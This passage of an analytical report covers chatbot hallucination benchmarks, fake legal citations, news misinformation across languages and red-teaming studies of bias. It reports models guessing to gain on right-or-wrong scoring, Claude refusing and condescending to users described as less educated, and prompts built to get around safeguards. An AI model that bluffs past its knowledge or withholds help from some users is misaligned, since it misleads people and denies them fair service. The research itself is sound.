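| Wrong | 40% | 26% |
| No answer | 5% | 52% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 40% | 26% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted answers | 42% | 54% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 89% | 33% |

The smaller model gives fewer wrong answers overall because it often declines to answer, but when it does answer, it is wrong more often than the larger one. A person deciding whether to trust an answer needs to know the share of attempted answers that are wrong. The last row measures how a model behaves when it lacks the right answer, regardless of how much it knows. Depending on the measure it chose, a company could truthfully advertise either model as the one that hallucinates less.

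Counting abstentions separately also shows when caution makes a model less useful. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tested how well models describe people, places and other things. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave a matching description for 38.8% of them, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama abstained more often. Some larger models were too cautious, with GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declining about half the questions. *KGHaluBench* recommends that a model that declines a question at least tell the user where to find reliable information.

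An abstention does not prove that a model has detected a gap in its knowledge. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about made-up concepts. Its six main models, mostly small open ones, invented a meaning 33.4% of the time. When asked whether the concept existed, they were wrong 16.2% of the time, so the wording of a question can lead a model to invent an answer it would not otherwise give. Gemma 3 hallucinated in 73.3% of cases and Llama 3.1 8B in 7.3%. But the models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, so their low hallucination rates may partly reflect a general tendency to abstain.

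### What current models get wrong from memory

The best current figures for questions answered without web access come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests other companies' models. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes its benchmark, which takes questions from authoritative sources in professional fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores 0. A wrong answer loses as much as a right answer gains, which is a penalty of 1, so guessing is worthwhile when the model is more than 50% confident.

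Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps the others private. Across 86 models, scores on the two sets differed by only 0.2 points on average, so memorisation of the public questions is probably not a serious problem.

Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' December 2026 leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% of questions answered correctly and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so the model got 12% of all questions wrong. Artificial Analysis defines its "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all the questions the model did not answer correctly, which gives Fable 5.2 a rate of 12/21, or about 57%. It would be misleading to say that the model hallucinates 57% of the time, because the rate excludes the questions it answered correctly.

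Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have a hallucination rate of 4%. When they lack the right answer, they almost always abstain or give a partial answer, so they got at most about 4% of all questions wrong. They also know less, or at least answer fewer questions. Neither scored above 64 overall, so neither can have answered more than about two-thirds of the questions correctly.

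OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* in September 2026 with a score of 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with little knowledge, had the lowest hallucination rate at that time, 1%. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2, is not among the top three for net score, accuracy or hallucination rate.

The best model depends on the penalty for wrong answers, so a hospital and a quiz team could reasonably choose different models from the same results. Suppose a cautious model answers half the questions correctly and gets 2% wrong, which gives it the same 4% hallucination rate as Gemini 4. With a penalty of 1, it scores 48 and Fable 5.2 scores 67. With a penalty of 3, which suits a user who wants 75% confidence, it scores 44 and Fable 43. At 90% confidence the penalty is 9, and the cautious model scores 32 while Fable falls to −29.

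### Whether memory errors are falling

When Artificial Analysis introduced the benchmark in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). For each later edition, the table shows the model with the highest accuracy. The April figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, and the September figures come from its report on Fable 5.1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

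| Edition | Most accurate model | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 |

The share of wrong answers fell by about two-thirds in eight months. The real improvement is probably larger, because in October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

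But progress has not been steady from one release to the next. Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%), but it also attempted more of those it could not answer. Its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%, and its net score stayed level. Anthropic found the same in its own tests of Mythos 5.1, which abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model with different safeguards.

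Claude Opus 5, a smaller Anthropic model, showed a similar pattern in July. According to The Decoder, it gained seven points on AA-Omniscience over Opus 4.8 but also answered more often when it was uncertain. Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. A month earlier, Anthropic had reported that hallucination was "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6.

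Models can now answer more questions correctly, which leaves fewer on which they could invent an answer. How often they guess when they lack the answer has gone up and down, even among one company's models over a single summer. Fable 5.2 improved on Fable 5.1 partly because it can answer more questions, but its lower hallucination rate shows that it also guesses less often when it lacks the answer.

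### Long answers and web search

To measure hallucination in a long answer, testers usually divide the answer into separate claims. The sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry" contains four. A grader, often another language model with web access, looks up each claim, and the hallucination rate is the share found to be false.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the technical report released with the model in August 2025, gives error rates for gpt-5-thinking with and without search. On three sets of requests for long factual answers, the model got 0.7% to 1.0% of its claims wrong with search and 1.1% to 3.7% wrong without it. These figures come from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*.

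The same model got 40% of SimpleQA wrong without search. A quiz question requires one particular fact, whereas a long answer leaves room for different facts, and the model will tend to include well-known ones. Adding true but trivial statements can also lower a model's error rate per claim.

Real users ask harder or messier questions than these tests contain. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, which covers real ChatGPT conversations, gpt-5-thinking got 4.5% of claims wrong, compared with 12.7% for the earlier model o3. It made at least one major error in 4.8% of answers, down from 22.0% for o3. It still made 7.2 correct claims per answer, against 7.7 for o3, so the improvement did not come just from writing less.

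These figures also show why error rates per claim and per answer can give different impressions. The average answer contained 7.2 correct claims, which at an error rate of 4.5% means about seven and a half claims in total. If the errors were spread at random, about 29% of answers would contain at least one. OpenAI found major errors in only 4.8% of answers, so most errors must have been minor or concentrated in a few answers.

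By December 2025 OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. AIgazine, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that errors rose with the first and then fell below GPT-5's level with the second. GPT-5 Thinking got 1.1% of claims wrong, GPT-5.1 Thinking 1.5% and GPT-5.2 Thinking 0.8%. The shares of their answers with a major error were 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8%, respectively.

Between August and December, GPT-5 Thinking's reported error rate per claim fell from 4.5% to 1.1%, while the share of its answers with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. OpenAI presumably changed the questions or how it graded the answers. Comparing figures from different system cards can therefore show a misleading trend, and only comparisons within one card are reliable.

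Some company figures are relative, which makes them even harder to interpret. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial questions (Peters, *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*). That could mean the share of claims that were wrong fell from 10% to nearly 5%, or from 2% to about 1%.

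Search helps most with facts that are easy to find but that a model likely didn't learn or retain in training. Kalai and colleagues note that search does not remove the incentive to guess, because under right-or-wrong scoring a model that finds nothing still scores better by making up an answer than by admitting it has none. Search can also bring in false claims from unreliable pages, which is a particular problem for news.

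### Faithfulness to a supplied document

When a lawyer uploads a contract and asks a chatbot for a summary, the summary should contain only what the contract supports, not what the model remembers from training. A grader therefore checks the summary against the contract rather than against outside facts. If the contract gives the wrong year for a company's founding, the summary counts as faithful if it repeats the mistake and unfaithful if it silently corrects it.

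The same sentence can pass a benchmark that checks facts and fail one that checks faithfulness to a source text, or the other way around. *AA-Omniscience* measures answers against authoritative sources, and a model that scores well on it may still summarize a document inaccurately. A small model that knows little may still write an accurate summary by copying carefully from the document.

Newer tests apply the faithfulness standard to whole pieces of professional work. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a benchmark by the legal AI company Harvey, with 120 private tasks from 24 areas of law. Three judges grade each piece of work against a list of requirements and check it against the documents supplied. Work that meets every requirement but contains a material hallucination gets no credit. This is stricter than measuring the share of claims that are hallucinated, and closer to what a client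 would expect, because one invented clause can make a contract summary useless.

Commercial legal research tools retrieve cases and statutes from a database and have a language model write an answer from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found that such tools still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. A tool can retrieve a real case and then misstate what the court decided, which is harder to notice than a case that does not exist.

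### Invented cases in court

The best public record of harm from hallucination concerns legal citations, because lawyers file their work with a court and their opponents have a reason to check it. In the first prominent example, *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, a lawyer had submitted ten cases that ChatGPT fabricated.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches AI and law at HEC Paris, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions from around the world that involve AI hallucinations. It records details of each decision, such as the court, the party, the AI tool, the kind of fabrication and any penalty. Some of the parties are lawyers and others are people representing themselves.

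The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* counted 129 such cases in 12 countries in spring 2025, including more than 30 that Charlotin had added in May. By 29 December there were 712, and courts had issued about 90% of those decisions that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gives the total for early June. Vaquill gives the total for October, when 1,492 of the cases came from the United States.

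| Date | Cases in the database | Average number added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| Late May 2025 | 129 | |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | About 2.7 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The total is still rising quickly, but the pace stopped increasing in 2026. Lawyers may have become more careful, the models may have improved, or one researcher may only be able to add so many cases a day. Charlotin also adds cases later than people file them, and a court may take months to issue a decision.

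Researchers cannot calculate a hallucination rate from the database because it does not include the total number of citations that chatbots have supplied to people writing court filings, including those that somebody checked and deleted. The number of bad filings can rise even as chatbots become more reliable. If the share of invented citations halved while the number of filings written with AI tripled, the number of bad filings would rise by half.

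The count also depends on detection. According to its scope note, reproduced in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the database covers court decisions and not the "(necessarily wider) universe of all fake citations". A fake citation enters it only if someone notices and a judge mentions it in a decision. Judges who have read about the problem are more likely to look for it, so the count can grow even if the number of fake citations does not. A case that settles early may not appear at all. Vaquill describes the database as showing "who gets caught". It is a poor basis for ranking AI tools, because a popular chatbot will appear more often than an obscure one that invents more citations.

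Researchers who use the data also have to choose which cases to include. A study at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society covered only American cases, and its sample became outdated almost immediately, according to the study. It also left out people without a lawyer, which makes sense in a study of professional conduct but removes litigants who may rely on a chatbot because they cannot afford anything else.

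Although the database has gaps, it shows that invented citations reach courts in many countries and that checking often fails, even among people with a professional duty to do it. Bloomberg Government reports that judges complain that these citations distract them from the merits of their cases, and opposing lawyers have to spend time looking for decisions that do not exist. Courts have begun to change their rules in response. UNC Law Library describes a new American court rule that requires verification that the authorities cited in filings "exist and are accurately cited".

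### Whether better models will solve the problem

The case for optimism is stronger than it was a year ago. The most accurate model on AA-Omniscience gets 12% of difficult questions wrong when answering from memory, down from 37% for the most accurate model in April. Gemini 4, a leading model, declines nearly all the questions it cannot answer. Under Kalai and colleagues' theory, there is no minimum error rate for a finished chatbot that is free to abstain.

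The incentives have also improved without any new law. Kalai and colleagues asked for mainstream leaderboards to penalize bluffing, and one now does. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, AA-Omniscience is one of nine tests in the company's main Intelligence Index. Developers like to lead that index, and a company that trains its model to bluff will lose points on it.

Capability is only part of the problem, because the developer also decides for every user how much risk is acceptable when a model guesses. A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer rewards any answer with a better than even chance of being right. That may suit settling a bet, but it is far too lenient for a drug dose. Anthropic's summer releases show that a company can make a model more knowledgeable and also let it guess more. Competition will correct this only if customers can see how models differ, which they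 can't do when each company chooses its own questions, grader and denominator.

Rising use also offsets falling error rates. If a chatbot gives 100 million factual answers a day, cutting the share with a major error from 5% to 1% still leaves a million such errors daily. A low error rate does not help a person falsely accused of a crime in one of those answers. Deployers also often choose cheaper models over the best ones. Gemma 3, one of the open models in *PhantomBench*, hallucinated in nearly three-quarters of cases when asked about made-up concepts.

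The court cases complicate the arguments on both sides. Charlotin's database kept growing by about five cases a day while the leading models improved a great deal, so waiting for better models has not yet ended the harm. But litigation is already heavily regulated. Lawyers were accountable for false citations long before chatbots existed, and the threat of sanctions did not prevent these cases. Those rules, however, punish the user and do not address the developer's choices about when a model should guess.

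Many of today's errors will probably become rare as models improve, particularly on well-documented facts and with search switched on. Better models are less likely to settle how cautious a chatbot should be in medicine or law. A modest rule could help by requiring developers to publish how often their chatbots answer correctly, answer wrongly or decline to answer on a common set of questions, with and without search. Buyers could then decide how much wrong answers should count against a chatbot in their own work. The rule would cost much less than a general duty to be accurate, and officials would not have to decide which answers a chatbot should give to disputed questions.

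## Do chatbots spread false news, and more so in some languages?

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people in its international survey get news from chatbots each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from Southern and Eastern Europe, so English-only tests don't measure the answers many of the new users get.

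Journalists and monitoring companies test chatbots on news in two main ways. Newsrooms ask ordinary questions about current events and have journalists grade the answers. Companies that track propaganda ask about claims they know to be false and count how often the chatbot repeats the claim, rebuts it or declines to answer. The newsroom tests are closer to everyday use, while the tests with false claims show how a chatbot responds when someone is trying to mislead the public.

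### What journalists found when they graded the answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on one of the largest newsroom tests of chatbots. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of four chatbots, in 14 languages. They chose questions that audiences had asked, such as "Is Türkiye in the EU?" Journalists rated each answer for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact. They also checked whether the chatbot had added opinions that readers might attribute to the broadcaster.

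Of the 2,709 answers, 45% had at least one significant problem, and 81% had at least a minor one.

| Chatbot | Any significant problem | Significant problem with sourcing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

The 45% counts answers with a significant problem of any kind. Only 20% had a significant problem with accuracy, and the four chatbots differed little on that measure, ranging from 18% to 22%. Gemini raised the overall figure because it often credited a broadcaster without linking to anything the broadcaster had published. The test may have encouraged this, because each question began by asking the chatbot to use that broadcaster's sources where possible, which few ordinary users would do. The EBU suspects that Gemini responded by naming the broadcaster without using its sources. Without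 Gemini, about 34% of answers would have a significant problem.

Many of the factual errors were outdated information. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot's answer also gave the date of Francis's death. Answers about fast-moving stories had the most problems. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

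The broadcasters have an interest in the results because they want more control over how AI companies use their journalism, and Canada's public broadcaster is suing OpenAI over copyright. They also graded only chatbots, so the results don't show how a summary written by a person in a hurry would have scored.

The BBC's own results suggest that chatbots were improving. In its first test, 51% of answers from December 2024 had a significant problem, and by mid-2025 the share fell to 37%. The EBU does not appear to have published a new round in 2026, and companies have since replaced the models it tested.

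### What happens when the claim is false

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, runs the best-known tests with planted claims. It takes ten false claims circulating in the news and writes three prompts for each: a neutral one, one that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious one designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025). In one case, testers asked whether the leader of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep, a story from a Russian influence operation.

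The first two rows of this table come from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), and the other two follow from them.

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Rebutted the claim | 51% | 65% |
| Repeated the claim, as a share of prompts answered | 26% | 35% |

NewsGuard attributes the change to web search. Chatbots used to decline many news questions because their training text ended before the events happened. With search they almost always answer, but they sometimes rely on obscure websites that propagandists have set up for them to find.

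NewsGuard's headline mentions only the rise in false answers, but as refusals fell by 31 percentage points, false answers rose by 17 points and correct rebuttals by 14. Whether users are better off depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer. If the two are equally bad, the chatbots improved, since the combined share of false answers and refusals fell from 49% to 35%. If a false answer does more harm, as it probably does during an election or a war, the chatbots may have got worse.

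NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of "more than 28%" for 11 chatbots in January 2026, the latest figure the company has made freely available. NewsGuard ran another audit in May, but readers have to submit their contact details to download the results. The same page invites them to get in touch about working with the company, so NewsGuard has a commercial reason to draw attention to chatbots' failures. Its figures may still be accurate, but they are harder to check when the details are behind a form.

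Reading a trend into audits this small is also risky. Each claim accounts for a tenth of the prompts, so one unusually convincing story can change the average a lot. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), the combined rate of false answers and refusals fell from 40% in June 2025 to 25% in July. Differences between chatbots are even less certain. The Decoder reports that Claude repeated 10% of false claims in August 2025 and Gemini 16.67%, which is three answers out of 30 for Claude and five out of 30 for Gemini.

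These rates also do not measure how often chatbots give false answers to news questions in general, because every prompt concerns a falsehood. Someone who writes a malicious prompt already wants false text. The leading questions are more relevant to the public, because people who have heard a rumour may well ask why something happened without first asking whether it did.

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots a neutral and a leading question, in English, about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. The test, described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), did not include malicious prompts. The chatbots debunked the story about three-quarters of the time. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that 12 of 180 answers, or 7%, did not challenge the story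 at all. Search engines failed on 18 of 120 results pages, or 15%, although their test was easier. A results page passed if it had just one relevant link that did not repeat the falsehood.

Most of the remaining chatbot answers were muddled. Meta AI, for instance, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Only in the sixth paragraph of its answer did Meta AI warn that it had found no official confirmation. Google objected that the test questions were "rare" and did not reflect normal use.

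A chatbot with web search can rebut a story more easily if someone has already checked it. Abu-Fadel cites research by Morgan Wack and others in which models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76% of the rest. However, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models gave misinformation about false claims both before and after the charity had written about them.

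Chatbots may be better at spotting famous propaganda than an ordinary slip of memory. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) changed one detail in questions about real American news. For example, an article about an avalanche near Lake Tahoe described the nine victims, but the researchers asked who the six survivors were and offered the victims' description as one option. Grok 4's accuracy fell from 96% on normal questions to 70%, and GPT-5's from 88% to 19%, barely better than chance. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time. The test covered only 100 English questions per model, but the false details are mistakes a well-meaning user could make.

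### Same-day news in six languages

The main part of Suzgun and colleagues' study offers the best recent evidence on whether chatbots perform worse in some languages. For two weeks in February 2026, they collected articles from six BBC services and had a language model write 25 multiple-choice questions a day from each service's articles. They asked six models with web search all 2,100 questions, each in the language of its article. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, GPT-5 85.0%, and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. When they removed the answer options on a later day, accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points.

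Average accuracy was between 88.9% and 91.3% in English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish, but 79.3% in Hindi, where every model did worst. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, so the problem also affects widely spoken languages. The good results in Turkish and Arabic show that it does not affect all non-English languages.

The models wrote fluent Hindi but often failed to find the right article. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more than any other site, including every Hindi news outlet. When asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, they answered 10–12%, based on English maritime reports, while the BBC Hindi article gave 7%. The researchers counted this as an error because it did not match the article, though they accept that such answers can be defensible as general knowledge. Some of the gap therefore reflects differences between sources more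 than false answers.

The researchers give other reasons for caution. They sent every question from servers in the United States, which may have pushed English pages up the search results. BBC Hindi also covers more local news, which is hard for chatbots in any language. Comparing questions on the same topic narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Every broadcaster in the EBU's study found errors. *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the EBU's press release, is in that sense right that the problem exists "regardless of language or territory". But the share of answers with a significant problem also varied, from 26% to 67% between broadcasters. The full report warns that the project was not designed to compare languages. Each broadcaster graded only about 120 answers, and some may have been stricter than others.

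Misinformation is a question of fairness, because chatbots are less accurate in some languages than in others. A Hindi speaker gets about twice as many wrong answers as an English speaker who uses the same product and asks equally sensible questions. She may also be worse off than she would be without AI, which is the baseline NIST chose. That depends on how well search engines work in Hindi, and NPR compared search engines with chatbots only in English.

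### The same questions in different languages

Researchers can avoid differences in news coverage by asking the same questions in each language. In *Left Behind*, Beibitkhan (2026) asked eight models 50 questions in English, Kazakh and Mongolian. Answers in Kazakh and Mongolian scored 13.8 to 16.7 percentage points lower than those in English but still read fluently, so a reader would have had little warning that the content was worse.

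*KatotohananQA* (2025) compares English and Filipino versions of questions about common misconceptions. Across 5,530 pairs of answers, models were right only in English 670 times and only in Filipino 70 times. (The paper's text gives the first figure as 650, but its table adds up only with 670.) Overall accuracy was about 95% in English and 84% in Filipino.

Translation can distort these comparisons. In the first results of *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), GPT-5 performed 17.6% worse in French than in English on a task that did not involve news. A shortage of data is an unlikely explanation, since French has plenty of training text. According to the paper, translation errors and scoring details can skew such results. Badly translated questions may therefore explain part of a gap in Kazakh or Filipino.

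Gaps between languages shrink when the model is given the relevant text and does not have to remember or find it. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) tested five models from different laboratories with questions about the same material in 18 languages. The average loss of quality in 16 mostly lower-resource languages was only 0.016 greater than the loss in Portuguese on the study's scale. This supports Suzgun and colleagues' view that better search would help Hindi users more than a cleverer model would.

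Small models may misjudge claims even when given the right evidence. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B classified 80% of claims correctly in English, 25% in Greek and 18% in Romanian. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 58%, 47% and 34%. Nearly all the claims were false, so a model that rarely labelled claims false would score badly. Both models are old and small, but deployers often choose cheap models.

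Chatbots can also struggle in languages with plenty of text. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) reports a NewsGuard audit in seven languages. In Russian and Chinese, chatbots repeated a false claim or declined to answer more than half the time. Yet Suzgun and colleagues found Russian accuracy close to English. The difference could be because the BBC questions had answers in reliable reporting, whereas NewsGuard asked about false stories, which may have more support on Russian and Chinese websites than on English ones.

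NPR describes a study in *Nature* with comparable results. Models gave more favourable answers about China's government when researchers asked in Chinese than in English, and the researchers found a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom. Adding more text in those languages could make this worse if the state controls much of what people publish.

### Different answers for different users

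A chatbot may also treat people differently even when they write in the same language. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions in English, each preceded by a short biography of the supposed user. On 817 questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. On 1,000 science questions the differences were smaller, and for GPT-4 they were not statistically significant.

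Claude refused nearly 11% of questions when a biography described the user as less educated and foreign, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. About 44% of its refusals to less-educated users contained condescending or mocking language. In many cases Claude answered the same question correctly for other users, so teaching it more facts would not have solved the problem.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because all three companies have released many newer models. The biographies were also often caricatures, and few people introduce themselves before asking a science question. But chatbots that remember past conversations can build a similar profile of a user, so testers should repeat the experiment on current systems.

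### What readers come to believe

The news audits measure only what chatbots write, so they don't show what readers believe afterwards. A false answer does not always produce a false belief, and some people misunderstand the answer. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants misread which side the AI had taken in 9.8% of cases.

An experiment on persuasion provides indirect evidence. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers told the assistant to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the always-right assistant 67% of the time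 and the always-wrong one 21%. Without this feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, and the always-right one did no better, at 38%.

News readers usually resemble the group without feedback, because nobody tells them afterwards that an answer was false. But the questions were puzzles on which most people had no strong views, and the assistant's replies were meant to persuade. A chatbot that repeats a rumour in passing might persuade fewer people, especially on a political subject where they have already taken sides.

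Chatbots can move people's beliefs about public events toward or away from the truth. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes experiments in which participants chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and a chatbot argued that it was true. The researchers then had another chatbot correct the false claims. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that conversations with a chatbot can also weaken false beliefs, but do not give people a lasting ability to spot falsehoods. In both studies, the chatbot was told which side to take, so neither measures the effect of accidental errors.

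The damage from accidental errors depends partly on whether readers check the answers. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 44% of chatbot users said they trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Across 27 countries and territories, 9% of people used chatbots for news, and 4%, fewer than half of those users, said they always or often clicked through to the original source. Clicking through may not help a Hindi speaker much if her chatbot relied on an English page and she doesn't read English.

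## Do diverse testing teams find failures that others miss?

NIST and many campaigners recommend diverse testing teams. The simplest argument for them is that a tester who reads only English cannot notice that a chatbot's Hindi answers are worse. The full argument has three parts: diverse testers provoke more failures, diverse raters recognise more of them, and diverse teams of developers create fewer. There is good evidence that raters differ, but much less that a tester's identity helps to provoke failures. The main experiment on developers found no group that wrote less biased code, though it produced one of the better reasons for mixing teams.

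### What Singapore's testers found

Most of the 54 Asian experts in Singapore's late-2024 challenge specialised in languages and cultures rather than AI. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), they tested versions of Claude, Llama, Cohere's Aya and SEA-LION, a Singaporean model for Southeast Asian languages, without knowing which was which. IMDA told them to write as ordinary users would and to avoid hacking tricks.

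Each country's experts had voted beforehand for the three kinds of bias that worried them most. They chose from a list of nine, adapted from an American benchmark, and could add their own.

| Country | Biases of most concern |
|---|---|
| China | National identity, geography, gender |
| India | Caste, religion, gender |
| Indonesia | Socio-economic status, geography, religion |
| Japan | Gender, socio-economic status, race or ethnicity |
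| Malaysia | Race or ethnicity, religion, socio-economic status |
| Singapore | Race or ethnicity, religion, socio-economic status |
| South Korea | Gender, geography, physical appearance |
| Thailand | National identity, socio-economic status, geography |
| Vietnam | Geography, gender, age |

The same label could cover different prejudices. Vietnamese experts worried about age bias against the young, because people in Vietnam tend to consider their elders wiser. A tester with an American checklist would also have checked for age bias, but probably against the old. Under "national identity", the Chinese experts listed Western prejudices about China, while the Thai experts listed insulting expressions that Thais use about one another. The lists are only a starting point, since they draw on an average of six experts per country, and IMDA says more research could expand them.

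The experts flagged 2,209 answers as biased, and annotators accepted 1,335 (60%). A single prompt was enough in 86.1% of the accepted cases. However, testers earned three points for succeeding with one prompt and only one point for succeeding with three, so they had a reason to keep conversations short. Bias was easy to find, but the 86.1% figure doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

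In one case, a tester asked a model for a conversation between three Singaporean men in prison for gambling, drunkenness and drug use, without naming them. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk man an Indian one and the drug user a Malay one, which the tester flagged as racial stereotyping. Someone who didn't know which ethnic group each name came from would have seen a harmless story. But a model that assigned one name from each group at random would produce this arrangement one time in six, so a tester would need to repeat the request before concluding that the model was biased.

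Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the accepted cases, which IMDA treats as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English. But they also accounted for 62.5% of all the cases testers flagged, so acceptance rates are more informative than shares of accepted cases.

| Language of the test | Answers flagged | Accepted as biased | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 829 | 408 | 49.2% |
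| Regional languages | 1,380 | 927 | 67.2% |
| Total | 2,209 | 1,335 | 60.4% |

Even this gap is hard to interpret because different people did the grading. Staff affiliated with IMDA scored the English answers, while each country had its own annotator for the regional language. If the English graders were stricter, the acceptance rates would differ even if the models were equally biased in both languages. IMDA also warns that the testers' language skills influenced the result and that they gave each model different prompts.

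Above all, the challenge had no outside testers as a control, so the results cannot show how much the testers' backgrounds contributed.

### Whether in-group testers provoke more failures

Google researchers had already made such a comparison. For *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) collected 8,360 conversations in which people tried to make a proprietary chatbot break its content rules. The participants all lived in the United States and wrote in English. For the rules on hate speech and discriminatory stereotypes, the instructions named a target group by race, gender or both, such as Black women. The researchers assigned half of these attempts to members of the target group and half to other people.

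Members of the group got the chatbot to break the rule they were targeting in 26% of conversations, compared with 29% for everyone else. They got it to break at least one rule in 41% of conversations, compared with 35% for everyone else. Neither difference was statistically significant.

This is the best direct evidence on the question, and it counts against the simplest version of the campaigners' claim. But in-group testers may be more likely to think of their group in the first place, and the instructions removed that advantage. Most Americans also know the stereotypes involved, whether or not they belong to the group. A tester who has never heard of caste would be at a much greater disadvantage when testing an Indian chatbot.

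*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a South Korean study, examined a prejudice that is less familiar abroad. Many Koreans regard students and graduates of universities outside the Seoul area as inferior to graduates of prestigious universities in the capital. The study recruited 20 of these students and graduates, who made 82 attempts in 45-minute sessions to draw out stereotypes about people like themselves. Of those attempts, 52 succeeded and 14 were unclear.

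Several participants based their prompts on experience. A private tutor had heard that parents in one competitive neighbourhood wanted only tutors from prestigious universities, so the tutor had the chatbot imagine such a parent gossiping after an interview. An outsider would probably not think of that scene, but might have found others that worked equally well. This remains unknown because all 20 testers belonged to the group.

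### Who recognises a harmful answer

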